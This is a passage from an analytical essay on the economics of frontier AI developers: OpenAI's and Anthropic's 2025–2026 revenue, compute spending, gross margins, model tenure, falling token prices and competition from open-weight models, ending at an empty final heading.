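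Zitron also doubted Anthropic's annualised revenue figures, which multiply a recent month's revenue by twelve. In *Anthropic's "Profitability" Swindle*, he found the figures of $14 billion in February and $19 billion in March hard to reconcile with a sworn statement that the company had taken in more than $5 billion "to date". The filed accounts support Anthropic, showing that it took in $4.7 billion in the quarter. The annualised figures imply monthly revenue of about $1.2 billion in February and $1.6 billion in early March. Luu recounts in *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?* that Timothy B. Lee found missing and double-counted dates in a spreadsheet Zitron had used to estimate Anthropic's 2025 revenue.

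Hardly anyone foresaw growth on this scale, not even Anthropic. Early in the year it forecast 2026 sales of up to $18 billion, according to Muppidi's *Anthropic Hikes 2026 Revenue Forecast 20%*. Luu defends Zitron against critics who say he predicted that OpenAI would collapse. Zitron had written that OpenAI would either collapse or raise much more money, and it raised the money. But Luu thinks a forecast of this kind is too safe to earn any credit.

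OpenAI's results in 2026 fit the sceptics' case better. Shares in SoftBank, one of its main investors, fell 10% in one day in April after a report that OpenAI had missed a revenue goal (Roytburg, 2026, *OpenAI's bad week misses the point, says tech analyst Gene Munster*). In March, Axios' *Don't get used to cheap AI* reported figures from the research firm PitchBook that put OpenAI's cash burn at $14 billion in 2026, up from $8–9 billion the year before. By July, OpenAI was leaning towards delaying its stock market listing until 2027, according to Quartz (2026). The disappointing funding round followed in October.

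Even so, OpenAI has enough money to last several years if it burns $14 billion a year. It had more than $73 billion in cash and securities at the end of March, and Zitron reports that it has since received $35 billion from Amazon, $30 billion from SoftBank and the $11 billion from the October round. The danger comes from the $750 billion it expects to spend on compute over three and a half years. Investors have become choosier about OpenAI, but they are still funding frontier AI. The October round valued OpenAI 47% higher than in March, and Anthropic's record share sale came weeks after Zitron had written that funding was running out.

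### Shortages and cheaper tokens

Defenders of the spending answer that developers have too little compute. Axios' *AI's compute wars* reports that Anthropic rationed use at peak hours and its paying customers suffered outages, and that OpenAI responded to the rationing by offering to double its own limits. Anthropic would be unlikely to ration compute if it had bought more than it could sell.

They also argue that falling prices enlarge the market. If the price of a token halves and customers use three times as many, they spend 50% more. Greater efficiency can raise total use of a resource, which economists call the Jevons paradox. Axios reports that Ramp, which tracks business expenses, found corporate spending on AI rising as token prices fell. Evans (2026), a technology analyst, considers it clear that developers earn a positive gross margin on inference, so the extra use should bring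 in more than it costs to serve.

Customers' budgets may limit this growth. Evans also says that finance chiefs were shocked by their bills for AI coding tools, and that Uber had used up its 2026 AI budget by about May. Uber had set that budget before the tools worked well, so the overspending is a sign of demand as well as strain on its finances. But Slok sees companies starting to treat tokens as a cost to keep down, and Zitron reports that some have capped their spending.

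A shortage of chips also does not prove that customers will pay for them all. Most of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went on research and development. If investors became less willing to fund that work, this demand could shrink quickly, even if customers used as much as before. Shortages have also ended abruptly before. Chips were very hard to get in late 2023, but by June 2024 Cahn found that most people he spoke to could get them fairly easily.

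## How long a model keeps its customers and its price

In Amodei's hypothetical example, each model sells for a full year and brings in twice its training cost. GPT-5 was OpenAI's leading model for only four months, which may have been too short to recover its development cost.

### What GPT-5 earned in four months

OpenAI publishes no accounts for single models, so Sevilla and colleagues reconstructed GPT-5's from press reports and company statements. They did the analysis for Epoch AI with the newsletter Exponential View and revised it in March 2026. They group together everything OpenAI sold between the release of GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and the release of GPT-5.2 on 11 December. This includes ChatGPT subscriptions, GPT-5.1 and older models such as GPT-4o.

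OpenAI's monthly revenue first passed $1 billion in July 2025 and reached about $1.7 billion by the end of the year. Sevilla and colleagues assume steady growth in between and estimate an average of about $1.5 billion a month. They also assume that GPT-5's tenure accounted for the same share of OpenAI's estimated inference bill for the year as it did of the year's revenue.

| August to December 2025 | $ billion |
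|---|---:|
| Revenue | 6 |
| Inference | 4 |
| Gross profit | 2 |
| Staff who do not work on development | 1 |
| Sales and marketing | 0.5 |
| Legal, office and administrative costs | 0.2 |
| Result before development spending | about 0 |

The gross margin comes to about 30%. To estimate the uncertainty, Sevilla and colleagues ran the calculation many times, drawing each uncertain input at random from a plausible range. In 90% of the runs, the gross margin fell between 25% and 45%. The margin after staff, marketing and administration was about minus 5%, with a range from minus 30% to plus 10%. These figures exclude the share of revenue that OpenAI reportedly owed Microsoft, roughly 20% or $1.2 billion.

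OpenAI spent about half of its inference budget on users who paid nothing. If it had served only its paying customers and earned the same revenue, its gross profit would have been about $4 billion, though some of those customers presumably started as free users.

Developing GPT-5 cost more than either figure. Sevilla and colleagues estimate that OpenAI spent $15 billion on development in 2025: $8.3 billion on compute, $4.6 billion on staff, $1 billion on data and about $1 billion on other items. They count towards GPT-5 only the spending between 16 April, when OpenAI released its previous flagship, o3, and GPT-5's own release. That was 35% of the year's total by their estimate, or about $5 billion, so GPT-5 earned back roughly 40% of its development cost during its tenure.

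The 35% looks a little high. Sevilla and colleagues assume that development spending was growing 2.3-fold a year. If it rose smoothly at that rate, only about 29% of the year's spending would fall in those sixteen weeks. The cost would then be $4.3 billion, still more than twice the gross profit.

### How long GPT-5 would have needed

At its average gross profit of $0.5 billion a month, GPT-5 would have needed ten months to earn $5 billion. But OpenAI's sales were growing. Sevilla and colleagues put its monthly gross profit at about $0.6 billion in December and $0.7 billion in February 2026. At that pace, GPT-5 would have earned the remaining $3 billion by late April, after a tenure of between eight and nine months. However, OpenAI was selling GPT-5.2 by then, and GPT-5 might not have sold as well.

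The answer depends a lot on the assumptions. The table gives the months needed if revenue stays at $1.5 billion a month. The first three margins are the low, middle and high estimates for GPT-5, and 75% is the middle of the range Tunguz calculated for serving customers in 2026.

| Development spending counted | 25% margin | 30% margin | 45% margin | 75% margin |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| $2.5 billion | 7 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
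| $5 billion | 13 | 11 | 7 | 4 |
| $7 billion | 19 | 16 | 10 | 6 |

The weakest point of the calculation is the choice of row, because nobody can say with confidence which one is right. The bottom row may be better because OpenAI had worked on reasoning models such as o1 long before April, and GPT-5 probably builds heavily on that work. But some of what OpenAI spent between April and August will help it build later models, which is a reason to use the top row. It is also unclear how to count failed experiments. If ten fail and the eleventh leads to GPT-5, an accountant could include the cost of only the eleventh in GPT-5's total, or the cost of all eleven.

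Within the study's range of margins, GPT-5 earned back its cost during its tenure only at the highest margin, and only if half of the spending was for other models. At a margin of 75%, the same sales would have covered the full $5 billion in a little over four months, so a model released in 2026 could pay for itself even with a tenure as short as GPT-5's.

The bundle still shows a loss when GPT-5.2 is added. By March 2026, GPT-5, 5.1 and 5.2 had together brought in about $4 billion of gross profit. Sevilla and colleagues think GPT-5.2 took at least two more months of development spending, which raises the bundle's development cost to over $7 billion. They thought the bundle might break even with another three months of sales.

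Keeping a model as the flagship for longer also helps less than these figures suggest. Before GPT-5's release, OpenAI was spending about $1.4 billion a month on development. If it had kept GPT-5 as its flagship for ten months and continued spending at that rate, GPT-5 would have broken even, but its successor would have started with $14 billion to earn back. Waiting longer between releases improves the return only if the developer spends less each month or its sales grow in the meantime.

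### How often developers replace their leading models

GPT-5's four months now look fairly long. The table lists the leading models that the three developers released between June 2025 and early September 2026. "By" means that a model was released in the month shown or earlier.

| Month | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | | | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | Opus 4.1 | |
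| November 2025 | | Opus 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 | | |
| February 2026 | | Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 | | |
| By May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | | |
| June 2026 | | Fable 5 | |
| By July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | | |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Fable 5.1 | |

OpenAI went through five flagships in the thirteen months between the releases of GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, an average of 2.6 months each. Anthropic's four lasted a little over three months on average, which is an upper estimate because the table leaves out Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5, also released in 2026. Google kept Gemini 2.5 Pro for five months and Gemini 3 Pro for three. A flagship therefore typically lasts about two and a half to four months, much less than the eight to eleven months that GPT-5 needed at its estimated margin.

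Developers release new models quickly partly because their rivals do. Sevilla and colleagues mention reports that GPT-5.2 came out of a "code red" effort at OpenAI to respond to competitors. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026, and OpenAI released Astra two days later. Less than three weeks after that, Anthropic was considering another model launch in response, according to TechCentral's *Anthropic weighs new model launch to blunt OpenAI's Astra surge* (2026).

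But a developer can release a new version without paying the full cost of a new model. GPT-5.1 was an update within the same family, while GPT-5.2 reportedly had a new architecture. If a developer trains one expensive base model and releases three improved versions of it, each version is soon replaced, but the base model earns money throughout. Developers rarely disclose which releases share a base, so the table may overstate how quickly they replace costly models.

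### How fast prices fall

A model can also lose value without losing its customers, if its developer has to lower the price. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of reaching a given score on a benchmark, a standard test of what models can do, falls by a factor of five to ten each year. If a flagship's successor arrives after four months, that price will have fallen by 42–54%. A customer who is satisfied with what the flagship could do at release can then expect to get it for about half the price.

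Other estimates vary widely with what they measure. Epoch AI had earlier found price declines of between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task, including a 40-fold yearly decline for matching GPT-4 on doctoral-level science questions. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, found slower declines within market tiers, with prices halving about every 1.1 years for cheap models and about every 1.55 years for mid-range models. These declines are slower partly because models within a tier keep getting better, so customers benefit from higher quality as well as lower prices.

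The decline can be abrupt near the frontier. In the same month as Astra's release, OpenAI announced GPT-6.1 Sol, which it says nearly matches Astra at a fifth of the price (listed in eChai Ventures' *AI agents*). OpenAI may have been willing to undercut its own flagship if Sol was much cheaper to run. When the price and the serving cost of a token both fall by half, the gross margin stays the same, but the developer earns half as much on each token. It then has to sell twice as many tokens to recover the same development cost.

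Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026) reports that the average price businesses in its expense data paid for a million tokens fell from $1.15 in March 2026 to 68 cents in September. The fall came partly from price cuts and partly from customers choosing cheaper models, in some cases because their employers had made a cheaper model the default.

The average price per token fell another 21% in the month to early November, while spending on AI rose 1.65% in October, according to *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026). If both figures describe the same customers, they bought about 29% more tokens for almost the same total. Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist, sees this as a risk for the developers, whose plans assume that customers' spending will grow quickly.

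Nolan reported that price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026. That was 3.4% of what the same usage would otherwise have brought in, and enough to have turned the third quarter's operating loss into a small profit. But some of the usage probably came because prices were lower, and growth in usage added ten times as much revenue as the reductions took away.

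The fourth quarter may look worse. An index of what customers pay for Anthropic's tokens fell from over $1.70 per million in mid-September to 83 cents in October, according to 许's article *AI交易裂缝扩大* on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. OpenAI's equivalent was 45 cents. The index dates only from June, and it reflects customers switching models as well as price changes, so the fall does not show that Anthropic halved its prices in a month.

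### How far behind open-weight models are

No single company controls an open-weight model, so its price tends towards the cost of running it. Once such a model can do a task well enough, a frontier developer can no longer charge much more for the same ability, so a release can earn a high margin only until then.

Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have been an average of four months behind the best closed ones on Epoch AI's combined capability index. In October 2025 the gap was three months. The gap was longer in later measurements of particular skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at about seven months for visual and spatial reasoning in September 2026, in a test of assembling IKEA furniture, and at six to seven months for cybersecurity in October. A British government institute had put the cybersecurity gap at four to seven months in August, according to Semafor's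 *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

Public tests may overstate the ability of open-weight models, because developers can train on similar questions. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and finds that open models are four to six months behind on those with public questions, but eight to ten months behind on those with secret questions.

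On nearly all these estimates, an open-weight model takes at least a typical tenure to catch up with a flagship, so the developer has usually replaced the flagship by then. Open-weight models therefore limit what older and cheaper models can earn more than they shorten a flagship's tenure. If an open-weight model had ended GPT-5's sales after six months, as in Dubach's example, GPT-5 would have earned about $3 billion in gross profit, $2 billion less than it cost.

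The models that have caught up are good enough to matter commercially. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, two Chinese open-weight models, can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic's sales grow so fast. 许 reports that OpenAI cut the prices of two cheaper versions of GPT-5.6 by up to 80% three days after Moonshot AI published Kimi K3's parameters. The timing suggests that OpenAI was responding to Kimi K3, though it was probably already considering a cut, because three days is very little time to plan one.

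Few businesses have left the frontier developers altogether. Open-weight models handle 19% of business usage but receive 4% of the spending, according to Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026), a yearly market study by a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic. If both shares cover the same customers, a unit of usage on an open-weight model costs less than a fifth of what it costs elsewhere. That gap gives customers a strong reason to move simple work to cheaper models. Matt Rogers, who runs the household technology company Mill, told Axios in *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) that the risk of businesses switching to such models was "existential".

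### What customers did when Astra arrived

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two days after Anthropic released Fable 5.1, which makes the launch a good test of how quickly customers move. Software developers can use hundreds of models through a service called OpenRouter and switch between them very easily. In the week of 7 September, OpenRouter's users spent more on OpenAI's models than on Anthropic's for the first time since February 2024, according to Marshall (2026) in *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*.

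Astra reached about 13% of business spending on AI in just over two weeks, compared with 8% for the Fable models, according to 凤凰网's *Astra两周抢走13%份额，Anthropic或提前发新模型* (2026). The article attributes the data to OpenRouter, but Marshall describes a similar chart as Ramp's. Some of Astra's share must have come from customers already using OpenAI's older models.

The shares of American businesses paying OpenAI and Anthropic changed little. Kharazian's figures imply that OpenAI's share rose by 0.8 percentage points in September, to 40.6%, while Anthropic's fell by 0.1 points. In October OpenAI's share did not change and Anthropic's rose by 1.1 points, to 44.8%. Spending on tokens grew 2.1% at OpenAI and 0.5% at Anthropic that month.

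These results fit together because many businesses pay both companies. In October, 56.8% of businesses paid for AI. Since 44.8% paid Anthropic and 40.6% paid OpenAI, at least 28.6% must have paid both, which is half of those that paid for AI. Such a business can move most of its work to Astra and back to Claude a month later without cancelling anything. Customer counts don't show this switching, and spending on OpenRouter exaggerates it because large companies, as Marshall notes, usually buy through negotiated contracts or cloud providers.

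Customers do sometimes leave. VentureBeat (2026) reported from Ramp's data that the share of businesses paying OpenAI fell by 2.9 points to 32.3% in April 2026, and that Anthropic overtook it for the first time. OpenAI had a net loss of about one in twelve of its business customers that month.

Much of Anthropic's earlier rise came from companies that had never bought AI. *The Great AI Switching*, a dashboard built on Ramp's card data, shows that Anthropic won 65% of first-time buyers in February 2026, up from 13% in March 2024. The share of its customers that had used another provider first fell from 78% to 34%. When so many buyers are new, a developer with an outdated model may miss out on new customers well before its existing ones leave.

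### Sales outside the flagship

Most customers don't use the newest model for most of their work. A month after Anthropic released Fable 5, it made up only 6% of the tokens that businesses on Ramp bought from Anthropic and 11.4% of what they paid, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis*. Fortune (2026) reported that its share of spending was still 11% a month later. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship at the time, accounted for only 23% of spending on OpenAI's models.

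That weakens the link between a model's tenure and its earnings. If nine-tenths of Anthropic's business revenue came from models other than its flagship, a rival's better flagship directly threatened only part of its sales. It also means that a model can keep earning money after its tenure ends. Tunguz calculated that the average model in use on OpenRouter in August 2026, weighted by tokens, scored about 23% below the best available. But many users had picked recent models from a cheaper range, such as Anthropic's Sonnet series, rather than old ones.

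A modest amount of later income would have been enough for GPT-5. Suppose it earned $2 billion of gross profit during its tenure, and that its monthly gross profit of $0.5 billion then halved every *H* months. The later sales would bring in

0.5 × *H* / ln 2 ≈ 0.72*H* billion dollars.

GPT-5 needed another $3 billion, so it would eventually have repaid its cost if *H* was a little over four months. But the $6 billion credited to GPT-5 includes sales of GPT-4o and other models that OpenAI had developed earlier. By the same reasoning, a fair account would credit those sales to the earlier models.

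Contracts and habits also keep customers from leaving. Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900% in September 2026, according to Sacra, which means that the customers it had a year earlier were together spending about nine times as much, despite the new models rivals had released. A combined figure like this can hide departures, and the five largest customers bring in about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue, so losing even one would hurt.

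Companies that build their own AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in several steps, may find it harder to change model developers. They need software that decides which agent does what, and many get it from a model developer. Marshall reports an August survey in which 52 of the 75 companies using OpenAI's agent tools had made them their main platform. For Anthropic's tools, it was 17 of 45. A company whose main platform comes from a model developer would have to rebuild part of its system to switch. But a third of those surveyed expected to combine a developer's tools with outside ones by the end of 2026, which would make it easier to change models.

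This kind of loyalty helps the developer but does little to keep customers on any particular model. A customer with a two-year contract with Anthropic will probably move to each new Claude model as it comes out, and would complain if none did. The contract gives the developer more time to catch up when a rival moves ahead. It may also let the developer spend less on successors, depending on what the customer would do at renewal.

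### Records that could settle the question

Menlo Ventures calculates that for every dollar spent on developing models in 2026, $1.70 is spent on using them. This is the most favourable of the broad estimates, but it compares development costs with revenue before subtracting the cost of serving customers. At that ratio, the industry would need a gross margin of 59% to cover development. Some of the revenue also goes to companies that sell applications but don't develop frontier models.

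A proper answer would need monthly revenue and inference costs for each model, including the months after its successor comes out. It would also need a record of development spending that separates work done for one model from work shared by several. Developers could divide the shared spending in different ways, but outsiders could at least check whether the method changed the answer. Records for three or four successive models would show whether the return was rising or falling, which matters more to the growth view than whether GPT-5 alone made money.

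If a developer published what the same group of customers spent before and after each rival release, with the prices they paid, researchers could estimate how much revenue an ageing model loses. This would help to separate the effects of growth and rivalry. The best evidence would come from a developer whose next model was several months late for technical reasons, because its sales during the delay would show how long customers were prepared to wait.

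## Whether revenue covers the next model at OpenAI and Anthropic

Accounts for single models are not available, so a cruder test is whether the revenue left after serving customers covers development spending in the same period. Anthropic passed this test comfortably in the first half of 2026, while OpenAI fell far short in the first quarter.

### The two sets of accounts

Anthropic's figures come from its prospectus, the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed with the American securities regulator on 26 October and updated with third-quarter results a week later. OpenAI has not listed its shares, so its figures are available only through press reports. The table is in billions of dollars.

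| | Revenue | Running costs | Profit or loss | Origin of the figures |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | 13.1 | 34.0 | −20.9 | Audited accounts, made public by the press |
| OpenAI, Q1 2026 | 5.7 | – | – | Press reports |
| OpenAI, Q2 2026 | 6.7 | – | – | Press reports |
| OpenAI, Q3 2026 | 10 | – | about −13.5 | Press reports |
| Anthropic, Q1 2026 | 4.7 | 6.4 | −1.7 | Filed, unaudited |
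| Anthropic, Q2 2026 | 11.6 | 10.6 | +1.0 | Filed, unaudited |
| Anthropic, Q3 2026 | 17.0 | 17.5 | −0.6 | Filed, unaudited |

Anthropic's results and OpenAI's 2025 result are operating figures. Anthropic's first-quarter loss of $1.667 billion is calculated by adding its second-quarter profit of $974 million to its first-half operating loss of $693 million. Cape Fear Advisors note that the *Financial Times* verified OpenAI's 2025 statement after Zitron reported it, which makes it much more reliable than the quarterly figures.

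Anthropic's third quarter suggests that early press figures are more reliable for revenue than for profitability. Before the company filed, Bloomberg reported revenue of $16.8 billion and an adjusted operating margin of 11%, according to Mowshowitz. The filed revenue was $16.956 billion, less than 1% higher, but the filed margin was 15%. A small change in what counts as a cost makes a big difference to the margin.

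It is unclear whether OpenAI's $13.5 billion third-quarter loss is an operating loss or a net loss. If it is an operating loss, the company spent $23.5 billion in three months and lost $1.35 for each dollar of revenue, a modest improvement on $1.60 in 2025. If it is a net loss, part of it may come from revaluing financial instruments, and the operating loss could be smaller.

OpenAI's sales growth sped up from 18% between the first and second quarters to about 49% between the second and third, slightly faster than Anthropic's. At their third-quarter rates, the two companies together take in about $108 billion a year, up from the $95 billion estimate based on OpenAI's second-quarter sales.

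Press reports put OpenAI's expected cash burn at $45 billion in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027, which investors and lenders would have to supply. In March, PitchBook had estimated only $14 billion for 2026. With revenue of a little over $30 billion, OpenAI would burn roughly $1.40 in 2026 for each dollar customers pay, about twice the rate in 2025.

*Anthropic's S-1, more on “Mo’ Money & Mo’ Problems”* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic's operations brought in $3.9 billion of cash in the first half of 2026, after using $1.5 billion a year earlier. Tully (2026) calculates in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* that about $3.45 billion was left after the company spent $482 million on equipment. At the end of June, Anthropic still held $131.7 billion of the $141.1 billion it had raised in total.

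Anthropic's operating cash flow is strong partly because it pays people in shares. Over nine months, it had an operating loss of $1.26 billion but a cash inflow of $6.6 billion. Stock awards and donation charges account for about $5.4 billion of the difference. Unpaid bills and interest on its cash could explain most of the rest. Had Anthropic paid the $5.4 billion in cash, its operations would have brought in only about $1.2 billion.

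### Gross profit against development spending

According to press reports, OpenAI had a gross margin of 39% in the first quarter of 2026 and spent $8.6 billion on development. Its gross profit of about $2.2 billion covered roughly a quarter of that spending. Even a gross margin of 100% would not have covered it all, because development cost $2.9 billion more than OpenAI's entire revenue.

The 2025 accounts also cast doubt on Altman's claim that OpenAI would be very profitable without training costs. Cape Fear Advisors report that Microsoft received about 81% of OpenAI's cost of revenue. Zitron put that payment at $6.05 billion, which implies a total cost of revenue of about $7.5 billion and a gross margin of 43%. OpenAI therefore made money on inference, as Altman said, but its gross profit of $5.6 billion was slightly less than the $5.73 billion it spent on sales and marketing. On these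 figures, OpenAI would have made an operating loss in 2025 even if it had spent nothing on development. Altman may have been leaving out stock awards, or thinking of a company that also spent less on marketing, but the accounts fit Lightcap's reported answer, that it was close, better than Altman's.

Kahn reports that in the first half of 2026 Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving customers and $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and development, a total of $12.1 billion. But according to EconoTimes, the filing puts total compute and infrastructure expense for the period at $8.945 billion, so the $9.7 billion cannot be compute alone. Subtracting Sacra's third-quarter figure of $9.863 billion from its nine-month figure of $18.808 billion gives the same $8.945 billion.

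The $9.7 billion is most likely everything Anthropic recorded as research and development, including salaries, stock awards and data. The company's running costs for the half-year were about $17.0 billion. Subtracting $2.4 billion and $9.7 billion leaves $4.9 billion, enough to cover administration and the $3 billion or more spent on marketing. If serving took at most $2.4 billion of the compute, at least $6.5 billion went to other uses, mostly development. Serving would then account for no more than 27% of compute spending, consistent with Downing's report that it was less than a third.

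On this reading, the two companies compare as follows, in billions of dollars.

| | OpenAI, Q1 2026 | Anthropic, first half of 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Revenue | 5.7 | 16.3 |
| Cost of serving customers | 3.5 | 2.4 |
| Gross profit | 2.2 | 13.9 |
| Development spending | 8.6 | 9.7 |
| Left for all other costs | −6.4 | +4.2 |

Anthropic's gross margin was 85%, according to Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*. A year earlier, in the first half of 2025, it was only about 12%. Revenue was $1.163 billion, and the cost of serving must have been about $1.0 billion, since Kahn reports that it then rose 135%.

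The two companies' margins may not be strictly comparable. OpenAI has far more free users than Anthropic. If OpenAI counts inference for free users as a cost of revenue while Anthropic counts it as marketing, the table exaggerates the difference in margins. OpenAI's revenue-sharing payments to Microsoft could also lower its margin without making its models more expensive to run.

How much each company chose to spend matters as much as its margin. OpenAI spent $8.6 billion on development in one quarter, while Anthropic averaged $4.9 billion a quarter. If Anthropic had spent at OpenAI's rate, it would have lost about $8.2 billion in the first half of the year instead of $0.7 billion. OpenAI's gross profit would still have been $2.6 billion too small to cover development spending at Anthropic's rate.

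### Revenue for each dollar of compute

Anthropic gives investors a broader measure it calls compute efficiency, which is revenue divided by all compute and infrastructure expense. That expense includes research and training as well as inference, so at a ratio of 1, revenue covers the whole compute bill but leaves nothing for staff or other costs.

| | Revenue, $ billion | Compute and infrastructure, $ billion | Revenue per dollar of compute |
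|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Q1 2025 | 0.38 | 0.94 | 0.40 |
| Q2 2025 | 0.79 | 1.39 | 0.57 |
| Q3 2025 | 1.38 | 2.05 | 0.68 |
| Q4 2025 | 2.04 | about 3.0 | about 0.7 |
| Q1 2026 | 4.73 | about 3.4 | about 1.4 |
| Q2 2026 | 11.56 | 5.6 | 2.08 |
| Q3 2026 | 16.96 | 9.86 | 1.72 |

Several of these figures come from subtracting one published total from another. For the last quarter of 2025, Tully gives both 67 cents of revenue per dollar and a ratio of 0.69, a discrepancy too small to matter here. By the third quarter of 2026, compute costs were 58% of revenue, up from 48% in the second.

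In 2025, Anthropic earned about 62 cents in revenue for each dollar it spent on compute. OpenAI earned 76 cents for each dollar it paid Microsoft, and somewhat less if its smaller suppliers are included. So Anthropic, which looks much healthier than OpenAI in 2026, was if anything in the worse position a year earlier. A developer's finances can change very quickly, and OpenAI's poor figures for 2025 do not rule out a similar recovery.

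Anthropic's ratio doubled in a single quarter at the start of 2026, when revenue rose 132% on the previous quarter and compute spending rose only 11–15%. This is the closest either company has come to the levelling-off that Amodei describes, and revenue immediately overtook the compute bill. But Anthropic may not have chosen to slow its spending. It was rationing use at the time, so it would probably have bought more compute if it could have got it quickly at a reasonable price.

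A shortage of compute can therefore make a developer's business look healthier than it is. A developer that ordered too little uses its chips heavily, which raises its revenue per dollar of compute, but it also frustrates customers by turning them away. The ratio would also rise if a developer cut back its research, though it might then have a weaker model to sell a year later.

The ratio of revenue to compute costs at which Anthropic breaks even depends on its other costs. In the third quarter, those other costs, excluding the donation charge, were $5.7 billion, a third of revenue. Compute could therefore take up to two-thirds of revenue, a ratio of 1.5, before the company made an operating loss. In the second quarter, other costs were 43% of revenue, so Anthropic needed a ratio of nearly 1.8 to break even.

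### Why Anthropic lost money in the third quarter

Anthropic attributes its return to an operating loss mainly to $5.0 billion of spending on compute under short-term commitments and $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching its employees' donations to charity. According to the amended prospectus, quoted by Rijo, the short-term compute "currently costs significantly more" than compute under Anthropic's multi-year contracts.

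The donation charge is unrelated to serving customers or developing models. Without it, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion, or 8.5% of revenue. That is almost the same margin as in the second quarter, assuming that quarter had no large donation charge. The company's own adjusted margin, which fell from 19% to 15%, also excludes stock awards, although they are a real cost of keeping staff.

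Short-term compute cost $5.0 billion, half of the quarter's compute bill. Without it, the bill would have been lower than in the second quarter. But Anthropic could have avoided only the premium it paid over the price of the same capacity under a long contract. It does not disclose that premium, so the table shows results for three assumed premiums.

| Short-term price above the long-term price | Premium paid, $ billion | Ratio at long-term prices | Operating result at long-term prices, $ billion |
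|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 25% | 1.0 | 1.91 | +0.4 |
| 50% | 1.7 | 2.07 | +1.1 |
| 100% | 2.5 | 2.30 | +1.9 |

A 13% premium would have been enough to account for the whole operating loss. A 50% premium would explain nearly all of the fall in the ratio from 2.08, though Anthropic may also have bought some short-term compute in the second quarter. A 50% premium is plausible because Patel's prices for ready-to-use capacity are at least two-thirds above the usual cost.

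Price cuts had a smaller effect on the ratio. Adding back the $600 million that they took off revenue would raise it only from 1.72 to 1.78. The loss was only 3% of revenue, or $567 million, so any larger item, including the price cuts, could appear to have caused it. The change in the ratio is more important because it shows that compute costs grew much faster than sales.

Anthropic paid the premium partly because it had ordered compute for a smaller business and had to catch up. Developers order compute a year or two ahead, and in the third quarter alone Anthropic took in almost as much as its highest forecast for the whole of 2026. If the premium is the price of caution, Anthropic has been able to afford it so far. Nolan reports that Anthropic expects its own dedicated data centres to replace the short-term capacity at lower cost as they open.

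### Whether revenue is growing faster than compute

Over a longer period, Anthropic's revenue has grown much faster than its compute bill. You finds that compute spending has grown about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Parekh puts Anthropic's revenue at $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.6 billion in 2025. If its latest quarterly revenue is annualised, Anthropic's revenue has grown about elevenfold a year since 2023.

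These are at most about half the figures Amodei gave Dwarkesh Patel for the same years. His numbers look like annualised rates at the end of each year. Sacra's estimate of an annualised $9 billion at the end of 2025 matches his figure for that year. Revenue grew at much the same rate on either measure, but the revenue available to pay each year's bills was a good deal lower than his figures.

| | Growth in compute spending | Growth in revenue |
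|---|---:|---:|
| Anthropic, yearly rate since 2023 | 4-fold | 11-fold |
| Anthropic, first nine months of 2026 on a year earlier | 4.3-fold | 13-fold |
| Anthropic, Q3 2026 on Q3 2025 | 4.8-fold | 12-fold |
| Anthropic, Q3 2026 on Q2 2026 | +78% | +47% |
| OpenAI, yearly rate | 3-fold | about 2.7-fold |

The OpenAI revenue figure compares the third quarter of 2026 with the average quarter of 2025. This covers little more than a year, so the comparison with compute spending is rough. It suggests that OpenAI's revenue has been growing about as fast as its compute spending, or slightly slower. If this continues, losses will grow along with the business.

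Anthropic's latest quarter broke the pattern. The ratio fell because compute spending grew at nearly twice its usual pace. A fourfold yearly increase in compute means about 41% a quarter, so revenue has to grow at least that fast to keep the ratio from falling. Revenue grew 47%, which would have been enough if compute spending had grown at its usual pace.

Revenue may not keep up even with the usual pace. Sacra estimates that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $65 billion in July to $80 billion at the end of October, or 23% in three months. If fourth-quarter revenue grew 23% and compute spending grew 41%, they would reach $20.9 billion and $13.9 billion, a ratio of 1.5. With other costs still at a third of revenue, Anthropic would roughly break even before any donation charge. If revenue grew another 47% instead, Anthropic would earn about $2.6 billion. Both projections leave out any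 savings from cheaper long-term capacity, which would improve the results.

Mowshowitz expects growth to pick up again in the fourth quarter, but Williams does not rule out that demand for Anthropic's coding tools is nearing saturation, and Anthropic warned investors that growth would slow. Anthropic also estimates, according to Sacra, that customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms contributed 5–7% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. That revenue, $1.7–2.3 billion, exceeds its operating loss over the same period. Stricter enforcement could therefore cost Anthropic more than its price cuts have.

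Further increases in Anthropic's gross margin will help less than the last one did. The rise from 12% to 85% multiplied the amount Anthropic kept from each dollar of sales by seven, while a rise from 85% to 95% would add only about an eighth. From now on, revenue has to grow at least as fast as development spending, or the company has to slow the growth of that spending.

### Which view the figures favour

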